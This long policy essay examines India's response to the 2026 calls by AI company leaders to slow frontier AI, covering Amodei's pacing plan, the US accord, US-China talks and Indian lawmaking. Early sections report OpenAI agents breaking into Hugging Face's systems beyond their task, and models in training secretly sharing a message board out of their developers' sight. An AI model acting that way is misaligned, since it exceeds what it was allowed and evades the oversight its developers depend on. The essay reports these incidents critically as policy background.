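# India and the calls to slow AI after September 2026

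## What the AI company leaders asked for in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of the leading Western artificial intelligence companies called on one another and the US government to slow development of the most powerful AI models. India also builds AI models, though none at that level, and its IT ministry answered that the country had no reason to pause. The terms the companies proposed strongly affect what India could gain or lose from a slowdown and how much say it could have in one.

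A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Only a few companies in the US and China make them, partly because of the cost of *compute*, the computing power used to train or run a model. Most frontier companies keep their models on their own machines and sell access, but anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model* and run it, so its maker cannot recall it. A *slowdown*, which the companies also call "pacing", means deliberately lowering the rate at which frontier models gain capability. A *pause* means stopping some kind of AI development altogether for a time.

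### The weeks before the call

On 28 July 2026, before the company leaders made their requests, staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with more than 1,000 signatories. They wrote that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece 2026). The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could later be used to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Automated AI development means AI systems designing and training their successors.

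Then, in an accident during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI learned only afterwards that models in training had shared a kind of message board for months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed about what the models could do and whether the companies were watching them closely enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his company had had similar but less severe incidents.

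A few days before that essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI to join Anthropic, quit the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build models that can improve themselves, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, which draws on AFP and Reuters.

Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, backed his call to slow AI development the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Two days later, an AFP explainer in the Deccan Chronicle, *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), also listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. In the Indian magazine Outlook, however, Singh (2026, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*)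 described Altman and Musk as backing the broader call for pacing while their companies pressed ahead. Anthropic was the only company to commit itself to any part of the plan in the essay.

### Who would slow down, and under whose checks

Amodei was worried about the speed of AI progress and about the Hugging Face break-in. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next generation, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. In the break-in, AI agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of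 damage. The essay's urgency depends heavily on this forecast, which comes from someone who sees unreleased models and also has a company to run.

The leaders asked for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align each one (make it behave as its developers intend) and build safeguards around it. Outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

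The plan has three steps, not necessarily in order. In the first, every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work. The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and asked governments to require it of the other companies.

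The second step is the slowdown itself, in which frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, the US and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, given how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei did not say how long a slowdown should last, but he thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. By contrast, in the best-known earlier appeal, a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause or slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak to show the faults that safety researchers needed to study and the time would have been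 wasted. By 2026, in his view, the models had become an almost endless source of evidence about such faults.

Every obligation in the three steps falls on frontier companies or on governments. A firm that trains smaller models, or builds products on another company's models, could carry on as before. Open-weight models already in circulation would also remain available, since the limits would apply to new development. Where the frontier begins is less clear. The AI Futures Project takes pacing to mean moderating when AIs "above a specified capability level" are developed in a given jurisdiction, and someone would have to set that level. If it rose with the best models, it would never apply to developers in a country behind the leaders, but a fixed level probably would eventually, since what a handful of companies can build in 2026 may be routine a few years later.

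Some critics objected less to the slowdown than to the people proposing it. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asked why the industry should regulate itself. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. Limits that the leading companies set for themselves may also keep them in the lead. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this concern because it includes outside evaluators, which he asked governments to make compulsory, but the limits on pace in its second step would still start with the companies.

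That step also poses a legal problem, because competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking US antitrust law. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The part of the plan that would do most to slow frontier AI development therefore had to wait for the US government.

### Washington's answer, and the talks with China

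President Donald Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger of AI, The Times of Israel reported. When he received the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at the White House later in September, he showed little interest in further safeguards, which he thought could make the US lose its lead in AI, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the site ChinaTechNews.

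The Trump administration is not alone in worrying about China. Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told the Indian news site Rediff that "if the US stops then maybe China will go ahead" (Das, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*). He did not expect the companies to stop developing models at all. His point seems right as an argument against a pause by one country. It has less force against Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping both the American lead and the export controls that restrict China's access to advanced chips and therefore to compute. Whether that works depends on how long the lead is and how well the controls hold, and people who agree about the risks of AI can disagree about both.

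The two governments agreed to much less. At the end of Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese statements together. They match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) judged that the summit as a whole produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

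On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would share methods for testing advanced models but go on competing, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. There was no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted. A week later, public statements still did not make clear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The arrangement is bilateral, so India has no seat in the talks and no right to an alert.

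At home, Trump accepted promises from the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord therefore overlaps with the first step of Amodei's plan but does little for the second. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed the accord, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump praised them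 for "tremendous self-policing", less than two weeks after Karpf had asked whether the industry should police itself.

### From an appeal to an outline for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made a more definite proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a US law on frontier AI with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government would gain the power to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

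In July the employees had asked for tools, and in September Amodei had asked for a slower pace without giving a figure. The new proposal specified a wait in days. It is hard to say how much this would slow anyone. If a new generation of models takes most of a year to build, a wait of two or three months would slow development modestly. If AI shortens the cycle to a few weeks, which is roughly what Amodei fears, the wait would determine the pace.

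To address the suspicion that a federal law might protect the companies, the outline would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and a company that complied with the law would still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both points, and with Amodei's view that the US has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. He disagreed with Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to set an example there. He considers the company's safety standards woefully inadequate and thinks its strategy encourages everybody else to race as well.

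Amodei still rejected a pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But the company delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. By the definitions above, this is a short pause in one activity at one company. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research, and it held back the general release of new frontier models while it improved its filters against misuse.

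OpenAI made its own proposal the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). This too would constrain only companies whose models are near one of these limits.

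The international part of Amodei's plan became narrower between his September and November essays. The September essay assigned the third step to "the US and other democratic governments", which includes India. The November essay describes that step as the United States pursuing coordination with China. India could still claim a place in the second step, in which democratic governments and industry are to govern the pace of AI together, but it has no frontier company to regulate.

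## The Indian government's answer, September to December 2026

India's clearest official reply came on Monday 21 September 2026, nine days after Amodei's essay. Officials at the IT ministry told the Press Trust of India (PTI), a national news agency, that India was "not at the frontier end" of AI work and so had no reason to "pause any of our research". Business Standard ran PTI's report as *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026), which identified the officials only as ministry sources. Remarks by unnamed officials commit a government less than a minister's speech would, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, could easily have disowned them. But they fit what the government had written about AI earlier in the year, so it seems fair to treat them as its position.

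### The argument for carrying on

PTI had asked whether India was considering a slower pace, given the alarm abroad. Set out in steps, the officials' answer was roughly this:

1. The danger that worries people comes from frontier models.
2. India does not build frontier models.
3. India's aim is to build applications, and models that work for its own people.
4. So India has no reason to pause its research.

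Few people would dispute that India is behind in AI. The IndiaAI Mission, the government programme that pays for compute, models, datasets and training in AI, supports *sovereign models*, which Indian developers build with state help to make the country less dependent on foreign ones. But according to Nadkarni (2026), in the digital policy column *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, eight of the twenty proposals on the Mission's list in late July were for small language models. Developers don't generally build small models to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI.

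The claim about India's aims also predates the September alarm. The Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the Economic Survey of January 2026, argues that chasing scale for its own sake is "neither efficient nor necessary" for a country short of capital, computing capacity, energy and infrastructure. The government's economists preferred AI for particular sectors, developed from the bottom up. This reason for staying away from the frontier rests on cost, so it weakens if training gets cheaper or India finds more money for it. The officials did not rule out building frontier models either. In PTI's paraphrase, India's intention was "not necessarily" to build them.

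So the argument holds for India as it was in 2026. If governments ever limit AI above a set level of capability, Indian developers could reach that level some years later, and the ministry would then need a different argument.

The claim about where the danger comes from is weaker. One of Amodei's two worries, AI that speeds up the making of its successors, does concern only a handful of frontier companies. His other worry was about agents that break into computers, which can be anywhere. An Indian firm that connects a foreign frontier model to a bank's payment system brings any faults in the model into the bank, even if the firm has trained no models itself. The line between frontier models and applications separates the people who train models from the people who use them, but it is little help in predicting who gets hurt.

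India's central bank had acted on this three months earlier. In early June, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) gave banks and other firms it supervises until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI, Nadkarni (2026) reported in the July *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. An RBI deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, confirmed publicly that the RBI and a forum of Indian regulators were paying attention to "Mythos-class" models, a label that comes from Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The RBI evidently did not think that India's distance from the frontier protected Indian banks.

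The officials' conclusion still holds despite this objection. A Mumbai bank exposed to an American model gains nothing when a Bengaluru laboratory stops work on speech recognition for Kannada. A frontier company might adopt a training method that Indian researchers had published, but this would justify care about a few kinds of publication, hardly a general pause in Indian AI research.

When PTI asked about a slower pace, the officials rejected a pause, which was easier to dismiss and went further than the company leaders had wanted from anyone. Nobody had asked India to slow down or pause.

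### Limits on others, and preparation at home

The calls to slow AI raise three questions for India: whether to slow its own work, whether to support limits on the frontier companies, and how to prepare for the effects whether or not those companies slow down. On 21 September the officials answered only the first.

A country can decline to slow its own developers and still want limits on how fast American developers advance. Switzerland, similarly, belongs to the International Whaling Commission but has no whaling fleet. India could also oppose such limits, perhaps because its firms rent frontier models and want better ones soon. India's absence from the frontier does not settle which position it should take. If anything, it makes the question more pressing, because a country that trains no frontier models can influence how fast they improve only by supporting or opposing limits.

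Two ministers came closer to the subject that autumn, though neither took a position on pace. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, chaired a meeting of Global South countries in New York, on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly, and told them that AI must not create new divides. The Hindustan Times reported this on 23 September, two days after the IT ministry's remarks, in *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). His concern was who benefits from AI, and a limit on pace could help or hurt poorer countries depending on who wrote it. It could give them time to catch up, or the leading companies could use it to keep their best models to themselves.

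Vaishnaw went further at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi on 23 October. He urged the countries whose AI ecosystems rank among the world's top three or four to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He also wanted human oversight across AI systems and their uses. India might well place itself in that top group without having a frontier model, because an "ecosystem" ranking can count engineers, start-ups and research papers as well as models. Shared evaluation resembles the outside checks in the companies' plan, but Vaishnaw did not propose that countries agree to slow down when a model fails.

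On preparation, Jaishankar offered a general direction. At the Global Technology Summit on 3 December he said AI would reshape the global order and make national capabilities and trusted partnerships crucial (Hindustan Times, *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships*, 2026). The two can conflict, because a country with strong capabilities of its own needs its partners less, while one that relies on partners has to trust them to keep supplying it. The RBI's order to the banks was far more concrete, but it covered one sector. For the rest of the economy, the most specific thing the IT ministry offered in September was a duty to report.

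### Reporting what AI agents do

PTI asked the officials whether the government would tighten the rules for reporting incidents, now that AI agents had acted on their own beyond their tasks. They replied that such incidents already had to be reported, because "cyber incidents include an incident of this nature". They added that the ministry would have to tighten the "norms, timeframe and content" of the reports and was already doing so.

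The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), the IT ministry's national agency for cyber incidents, set India's general rule on reporting them in directions it issued in April 2022 under the Information Technology Act. Service providers, online intermediaries, data centres, companies and government organisations must report an incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing or hearing of it. Reportable incidents include unauthorised access to computer systems and data, and attacks or suspicious activity affecting AI applications.

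The officials were right about break-ins like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face. If an AI agent broke into an Indian company's servers, the company would have six hours to tell CERT-In, just as it would if the intruder were a person.

Their case was weaker for other kinds of misbehaviour. The models OpenAI was training shared a message board for months, which was alarming but is hard to describe as unauthorised access to anybody's system. It is also hard to describe that way when an agent exceeds its instructions inside its own user's network, using passwords the user gave it. A rule about cyber incidents starts from an attack on a computer, whereas the September worry was about what the agent was trying to do, and an agent can misbehave seriously before it attacks anything.

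The victim of a break-in may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, whose model it ran on, or what task it had been given. The developer can find this out, though OpenAI did so only afterwards, and a developer in California has little reason to think of CERT-In when an agent misbehaves in an internal test. If the ministry wants to learn about AI agents, changing the content of the reports would probably help more than changing the deadline. It could require firms to state whether an AI system was involved, which one, and what its instructions were. The current six-hour deadline is already short compared with the 24 hours that the European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, allows for a first warning.

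These details matter more for India than they might for the US and China, which have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. The Indian government will learn of an incident mainly through its own reporting rules, unless a foreign company or government chooses to inform it.

### The turn towards a law

For years the government had rejected calls for an AI law. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI in the country" (quoted by the think tank Carnegie India, 2024). The policy was not quite as firm as this suggested, since at about the same time the IT ministry published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that referred to regulating high-risk AI systems.

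In March 2024 the ministry abruptly departed from that approach. It issued an advisory, effective at once, that required companies to get official approval before offering some kinds of AI model to Indians, as Carnegie India recounted. Companies also had to guard against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of people). The advisory startled the industry and drew sharp criticism, and the ministry, which had prepared little, withdrew it within weeks. The episode looks more interesting after September 2026 because a permission rule would give India, with its many users, real influence over frontier companies. India cannot decide how fast Anthropic trains its next model, but it could decide whether Indian customers may use the result.

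The government had set out its considered view on 5 November 2025, when the IT ministry released its AI Governance Guidelines, which contain seven principles, and recommendations in six areas. One principle, "Innovation over Restraint", is close to the answer officials gave in September 2026. The ministry called its approach risk-based. According to *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, the dangers listed in the guidelines include misinformation, deepfakes, algorithmic bias and unintended harm to society. The ministry recommended reviewing existing laws for gaps, for instance on liability, copyright, data protection and the misuse of generative AI. It also proposed three new bodies: a governance group, an expert committee and an AI safety institute.

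The guidelines are recommendations, and the government did not want to go beyond them at the time. On 19 December 2025 it told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that existing laws and industry regulators could be used to apply the framework and that a single AI law for all sectors was not needed at that stage, EconoTimes reported. When a problem looked urgent, the government changed the rules under an existing act. In February 2026, for example, it gave online platforms three hours to take down AI-generated content after a court or competent authority flags it. In April it set up the AI Governance and Economic Group, in which ministries coordinate their policies with advice from an expert committee. The IndiaAI Safety Institute, under the IndiaAI Mission, was to work on Indian safety research, evaluation methods and standards, according to Nadkarni.

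The government's view on legislation then changed, before the company leaders had called for a slowdown. On 11 June 2026 Vaishnaw told PTI that India needed a new law for AI, because the world of AI was very different from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said existing laws had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, which the government had dealt with through new rules. But he said "we may need to make a new law", since new threats were emerging and the time for regulation "is getting right" (Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Six days later he announced that the ministry would start consulting interested groups and drafting a law.

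The September calls may have added urgency to India's later announcements, but Indian officials were already acting before then, and their main stated reasons were cyber threats and deepfakes. On 17 September, in the week after Amodei's essay appeared, Vaishnaw spoke about safety in broader terms. He said that regulation always has a role when a new technology arrives, and that it is mainly about the safety of users. He thought AI was harder than nuclear technology in this respect, because people can more easily imagine how to keep a physical technology safe.

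Four days later his officials said there was no need to pause. The two statements are compatible, because the minister wanted rules about how people use AI and the officials were defending the pace of Indian AI research. The government evidently wanted both stricter rules for products and faster research.

### The American pact that India was told not to copy

While the ministry was working out its approach, the US produced a pact that could serve as a template. On 4 October PTI reported that industry experts thought India should not copy it (Deccan Chronicle, *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact*, 2026). They wanted an Indian safety framework suited to the country's languages, scale and emphasis on applications, and a commitment uniting all interested parties against risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks.

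The pact was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the American companies had signed five days earlier. Its promises of audits and board oversight are not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). The agreed standards include protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, the fault behind the Hugging Face break-in. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force later (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026).

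The experts were right that the accord would be a poor model, though there is a simpler reason than language or scale. It covers frontier AI, and its signatories are the companies that build it and the company that makes their chips. India has no such companies, so Indian developers who signed the same text would be promising to audit systems they do not have.

An Indian agreement with the *American* companies could cover what they owe their Indian customers, such as prompt notice of incidents, access to audit results, or tests in Indian languages. If the audits under the US accord work, Indian users will benefit even without such an agreement, because they use the same models. But the Indian government will have no say in what the auditors look for, and a model that behaves well in English may behave worse in Tamil.

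PTI's experts disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough, and the government's own position was also somewhat unclear. Four days after the experts' comments appeared, Vaishnaw said in a speech that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks of AI, and promised a paper on how to regulate AI.

### The consultation paper and its delay

Vaishnaw made the promise on 8 October in India, at the launch of the World Bank's World Development Report. He said the "time has come" for AI regulation (Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026)) and that his department would issue a consultation paper within a month. A consultation paper comes near the start of the legislative process in India. The ministry sets out the problems and perhaps some options, and the public and industry comment before the ministry settles on a bill for Parliament. The Hindustan Times' *India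 to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described this paper as the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework. The minister meant that laws alone could not regulate AI and that technical tools would also be needed. Software that detects deepfakes is one example, and the IndiaAI Mission already funds projects on it.

The paper's most important subject was to be "safety related to AI use", followed by deepfakes. Vaishnaw called deepfakes a nuisance that could cause huge problems in society, and said they were improving so quickly that people found them hard to tell from genuine material. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists his remaining subjects as other harms from AI, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, training in new skills, and making sure that no section of society is left behind.

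IANS's account of the speech does not mention frontier models, and the phrase about AI *use* may explain why. A law on use applies when somebody deploys a system, publishes its output or suffers harm from it. Limits on the frontier would have to apply earlier, while a company is training a model or using one to build the next. Some of Vaishnaw's subjects do bear indirectly on frontier models. Sensible rules on AI and cybersecurity, for example, would be hard to write without considering what the strongest models can do to a network. But in early October the government planned a law on AI's consequences inside India, with nothing on the pace of development anywhere.

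On 23 October, at the same NDTV event where he called for shared principles of evaluation, Vaishnaw said the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that now demanded legislation, according to the Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). Ten months earlier, his government had told Parliament that no general law was necessary. He did not explain the change, EconoTimes observed, nor did he set out draft obligations for the sectors he named as rapid adopters of AI, including banking, insurance and manufacturing. He now expected the consultation paper in the "coming weeks" but gave no date.

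The month ended on 8 November. On 6 December the ministry had still not published the consultation paper, and it attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026)). The newspaper linked the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages.

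The explanation for the delay is plausible. If AI can weaken the encryption that Indian banks depend on, a cybersecurity chapter written in early October may well have needed rewriting by December. The explanation could also be an excuse, since the deadline had already softened from "within a month" to "coming weeks" by 23 October, and any ministry would find it hard to write a paper on deepfakes, cybersecurity, mental health and jobs in thirty days.

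Whatever its motives, the ministry had changed its account of how frontier models affect India. In September its officials treated them as a foreign matter that gave India no reason to alter its plans, but in December it cited advanced models as the reason it could not finish its own paper. The change shows that the ministry could not prepare for AI at home without keeping up with companies abroad, though it does not undermine the case against pausing Indian research, which rests on what Indian developers build. The paper, when it comes, will probably have to discuss foreign companies' models in some form.

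Waiting for the frontier to settle would be a poor plan, because it shows no sign of settling. Indian technology law also moves slowly. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and the act takes full effect only on 13 May 2027, as Nadkarni noted. On the same timetable, an AI law would take full effect in about 2030, even if Parliament passed it next year. Amodei's warning in September was about the following six to twelve months. If the frontier companies slowed down, one of the first benefits to India would be time to write its rules before the models they describe are out of date.

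## Commentators who say India should carry on

The IT ministry argued mainly from what Indian developers do not build. Commentators who reached the same conclusion gave further reasons. They argued that India needs to put AI to use, that a delay would set back abilities it is only starting to build, and that it might do better to study a different kind of AI. Not all of them were responding to Amodei. One spoke in July, and two wrote in October without mentioning a slowdown. Each argument should therefore be assessed separately as a reason for India to keep working on AI and as a reason to want the frontier companies to keep up their speed.

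### Adoption first

Analysts who spoke to the Singapore broadcaster CNA thought that getting AI into wider use and managing the consequences was a more pressing concern for India than an existential threat from AI. This is because India is not yet pushing the frontier, according to CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (1 October 2026).

"More immediate" ranks the two concerns but leaves open whether the threat is real. The ranking matters if the two tasks compete for the same people or money, and mostly they don't, because the officials who would bring AI into district hospitals are not the diplomats who would discuss limits on training runs. The tasks might compete for goodwill, though. India wants American chips and investment, Trump has shown little interest in further safeguards, and any influence India uses to promote a slowdown is unavailable for other purposes. That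 seems to me a reason to support a slowdown quietly, but a poor reason to oppose one.

Amitabh Kant, who used to run the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, and later represented India in G20 negotiations, had made a more ambitious version of the argument in July. Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race* reports his remarks at an event on the green economy. Kant wants India to use AI better than any other country in healthcare, education, manufacturing and city-building, even if it never has the biggest language model. He expects another 500 million Indians to move to cities over three decades, which leaves room for nearly 500 new urban centres. He doesn't think India must lead in every part of the AI supply chain: "You have to be a champion of some nodes." He suggests AI talent, data from a rapidly digitising economy, public policy, and data centres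 that run on renewable power.

Kant's plan is sensible for India and needs little from the frontier. A delay of a year or two in frontier models, which is about what Amodei had in mind, would hardly affect a city that takes thirty years to build. It may not affect businesses much either. Das reported in September that many enterprises are getting advice to use cheaper, less capable models for now. If the advice is good, they still have plenty to do with existing models. Of Kant's four nodes, the data centres probably depend most on how fast the frontier companies grow.

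Supporters of adoption have one decent reason to oppose a slowdown, which is that the previous level of ability tends to get cheaper when a stronger model comes out. A clinic that cannot afford the best model today might be able to afford one equally capable in two years. Limits on new models could hold back some of those price cuts. But prices also fall for other reasons, such as better chips and more efficient small models, and limits on the most advanced models would mostly not affect those.

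The CNA analysts' other task, managing the consequences, gets harder as AI speeds up. Kant rejected fears that AI will destroy jobs, arguing that every major technological revolution eventually created new industries and new kinds of work. The outlook is less optimistic according to an article on the website of NITI Aayog, his old institution: AI won't end work, but it may make entry-level jobs scarce. Even if Kant is right about the long run, his remedy of teaching AI much earlier in schools and colleges will take years. A child who starts such lessons at ten in 2027 will be looking for a first job in the late 2030s. The remedy assumes that the labour market won't change faster than schools can prepare students, which is more likely if frontier AI advances more slowly.

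Some people who want India to carry on reject adoption as the measure of success. One is Vivek Raghavan, who co-founded Sarvam, a start-up that builds sovereign models, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026) reports that he compared India's position with the colonial trade in which it exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth. In his view, India now exports data and imports intelligence, and must avoid becoming a "digital colony". The comparison is imperfect, because India can keep a copy of the data it exports, which it could not do with cotton. But Raghavan has found a gap in Kant's plan, since a country could use AI better than any other and still have no control over the price, terms or behaviour of the systems it uses.

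### What a delay would cost

In *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026), published in Business Standard a week after the ministry's remarks, Sweta Kumari argued that a pause in American frontier development does not necessarily give India a reason to stop building applications, models and infrastructure. She wrote that slowing down could delay capabilities "that are still emerging". The projects that could be delayed include speech, video and healthcare models that the IndiaAI Mission supports, along with general language models.

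A good argument against slowing Indian work is that delay probably sets back beginners more than leaders, since people learn to train models largely by training them. A team that has built ten models can skip one without forgetting much, but a team on its second may lose its engineers to a foreign company during the wait, and their replacements will repeat the same mistakes.

For the same reason, India could gain if the leading developers slow down and it does not. Suppose Indian developers are two years behind the frontier and both sides advance at the same speed. If the frontier companies then went at half speed for two years, they would make one year's normal progress while India made two, and the gap would shrink from two years to one. The real gain would be smaller, because Indian developers learn from the methods and open-weight models of more advanced developers, and a slower frontier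 would give them less to learn from. Still, it's hard to find numbers for which a slowdown elsewhere leaves India further behind.

Kant's view of competition is hard to reconcile with Kumari's. "The race is never won by the first mover," he said in July, pointing to companies that entered late and changed the game. "Never" is too strong. Google entered web search late, but Taiwan's TSMC more or less invented the business of making chips to other firms' designs in 1987 and still leads it. If Kant is even roughly right, though, a delay of a year or so would do India limited harm, and the argument from delay is somewhat less urgent.

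Kant could also be right about the past but wrong about AI. Late entrants have usually caught up because the leader's advantage did not grow by itself, so competitors could hire its staff, copy its product or wait for its patents to expire. The loop that worries Amodei would give the leading company better tools to extend its lead, and a latecomer's chances would get worse every year. Kant's optimism about late entry is therefore most plausible if somebody has slowed that loop down.

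Some kinds of slowdown would still hurt India, such as one with rules only the largest firms could afford to meet. Even Indian writers who take the danger seriously are often suspicious of the companies. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, allow that Amodei, Altman and Musk may have self-serving reasons for backing the calls, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. An Indian government that shared this suspicion would have good reason to bargain over the terms of a slowdown, but it would need a further argument to reject the idea altogether.

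### A small share of the danger

Kumari and the CNA analysts share the ministry's premise that India is not at the frontier. It is fair to conclude from this that the models India trains add little to the risk, but concluding that India therefore has little to do about the risk would be inconsistent with its position on climate change.

In climate negotiations, India has argued for decades that the countries that emitted most of the carbon dioxide should cut first and deepest. It has used its own low emissions per person to resist early limits on its growth, but it has also pressed rich countries to cut faster, because emissions from anywhere harm Indian farmers and coastal towns. A country that contributes little to a shared danger has grounds to ask for restraint from those that contribute more.

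In *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026), the columnist Ajay Kumar came close to applying this reasoning to AI. He granted that India lacks frontier capability but insisted that "the consequences are universal".

The analogy with carbon emissions is imperfect in one respect, because the worst dangers of AI may come from the few most capable systems, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. An Indian pause would therefore achieve even less than an Indian emissions cut, which would at least help a little. This strengthens the case for carrying on at home, but it is still just as reasonable to ask the frontier companies to slow down.

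### Research into a cheaper kind of intelligence

Suresh Prabhu, a former Union minister, and Shobhit Mathur, the vice-chancellor of Rishihood University, want India to look for something the frontier companies have missed. *India's AI opportunity lies beyond the race for bigger models* (Prabhu and Mathur, 2026) begins with a child who sees a few chairs of different shapes and can then recognise one she has never seen. Her brain runs on about 20 watts, while OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing in AI.

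At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. If each GPU draws around a kilowatt, 100,000 of them use that much in about two minutes. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because a child inherits a nervous system shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, while a model starts from close to nothing, and millions of people can then use the model produced by a single training run. But none of this explains how a child learns so much from so few examples, and Prabhu and Mathur are right that nobody has a satisfactory theory of it.

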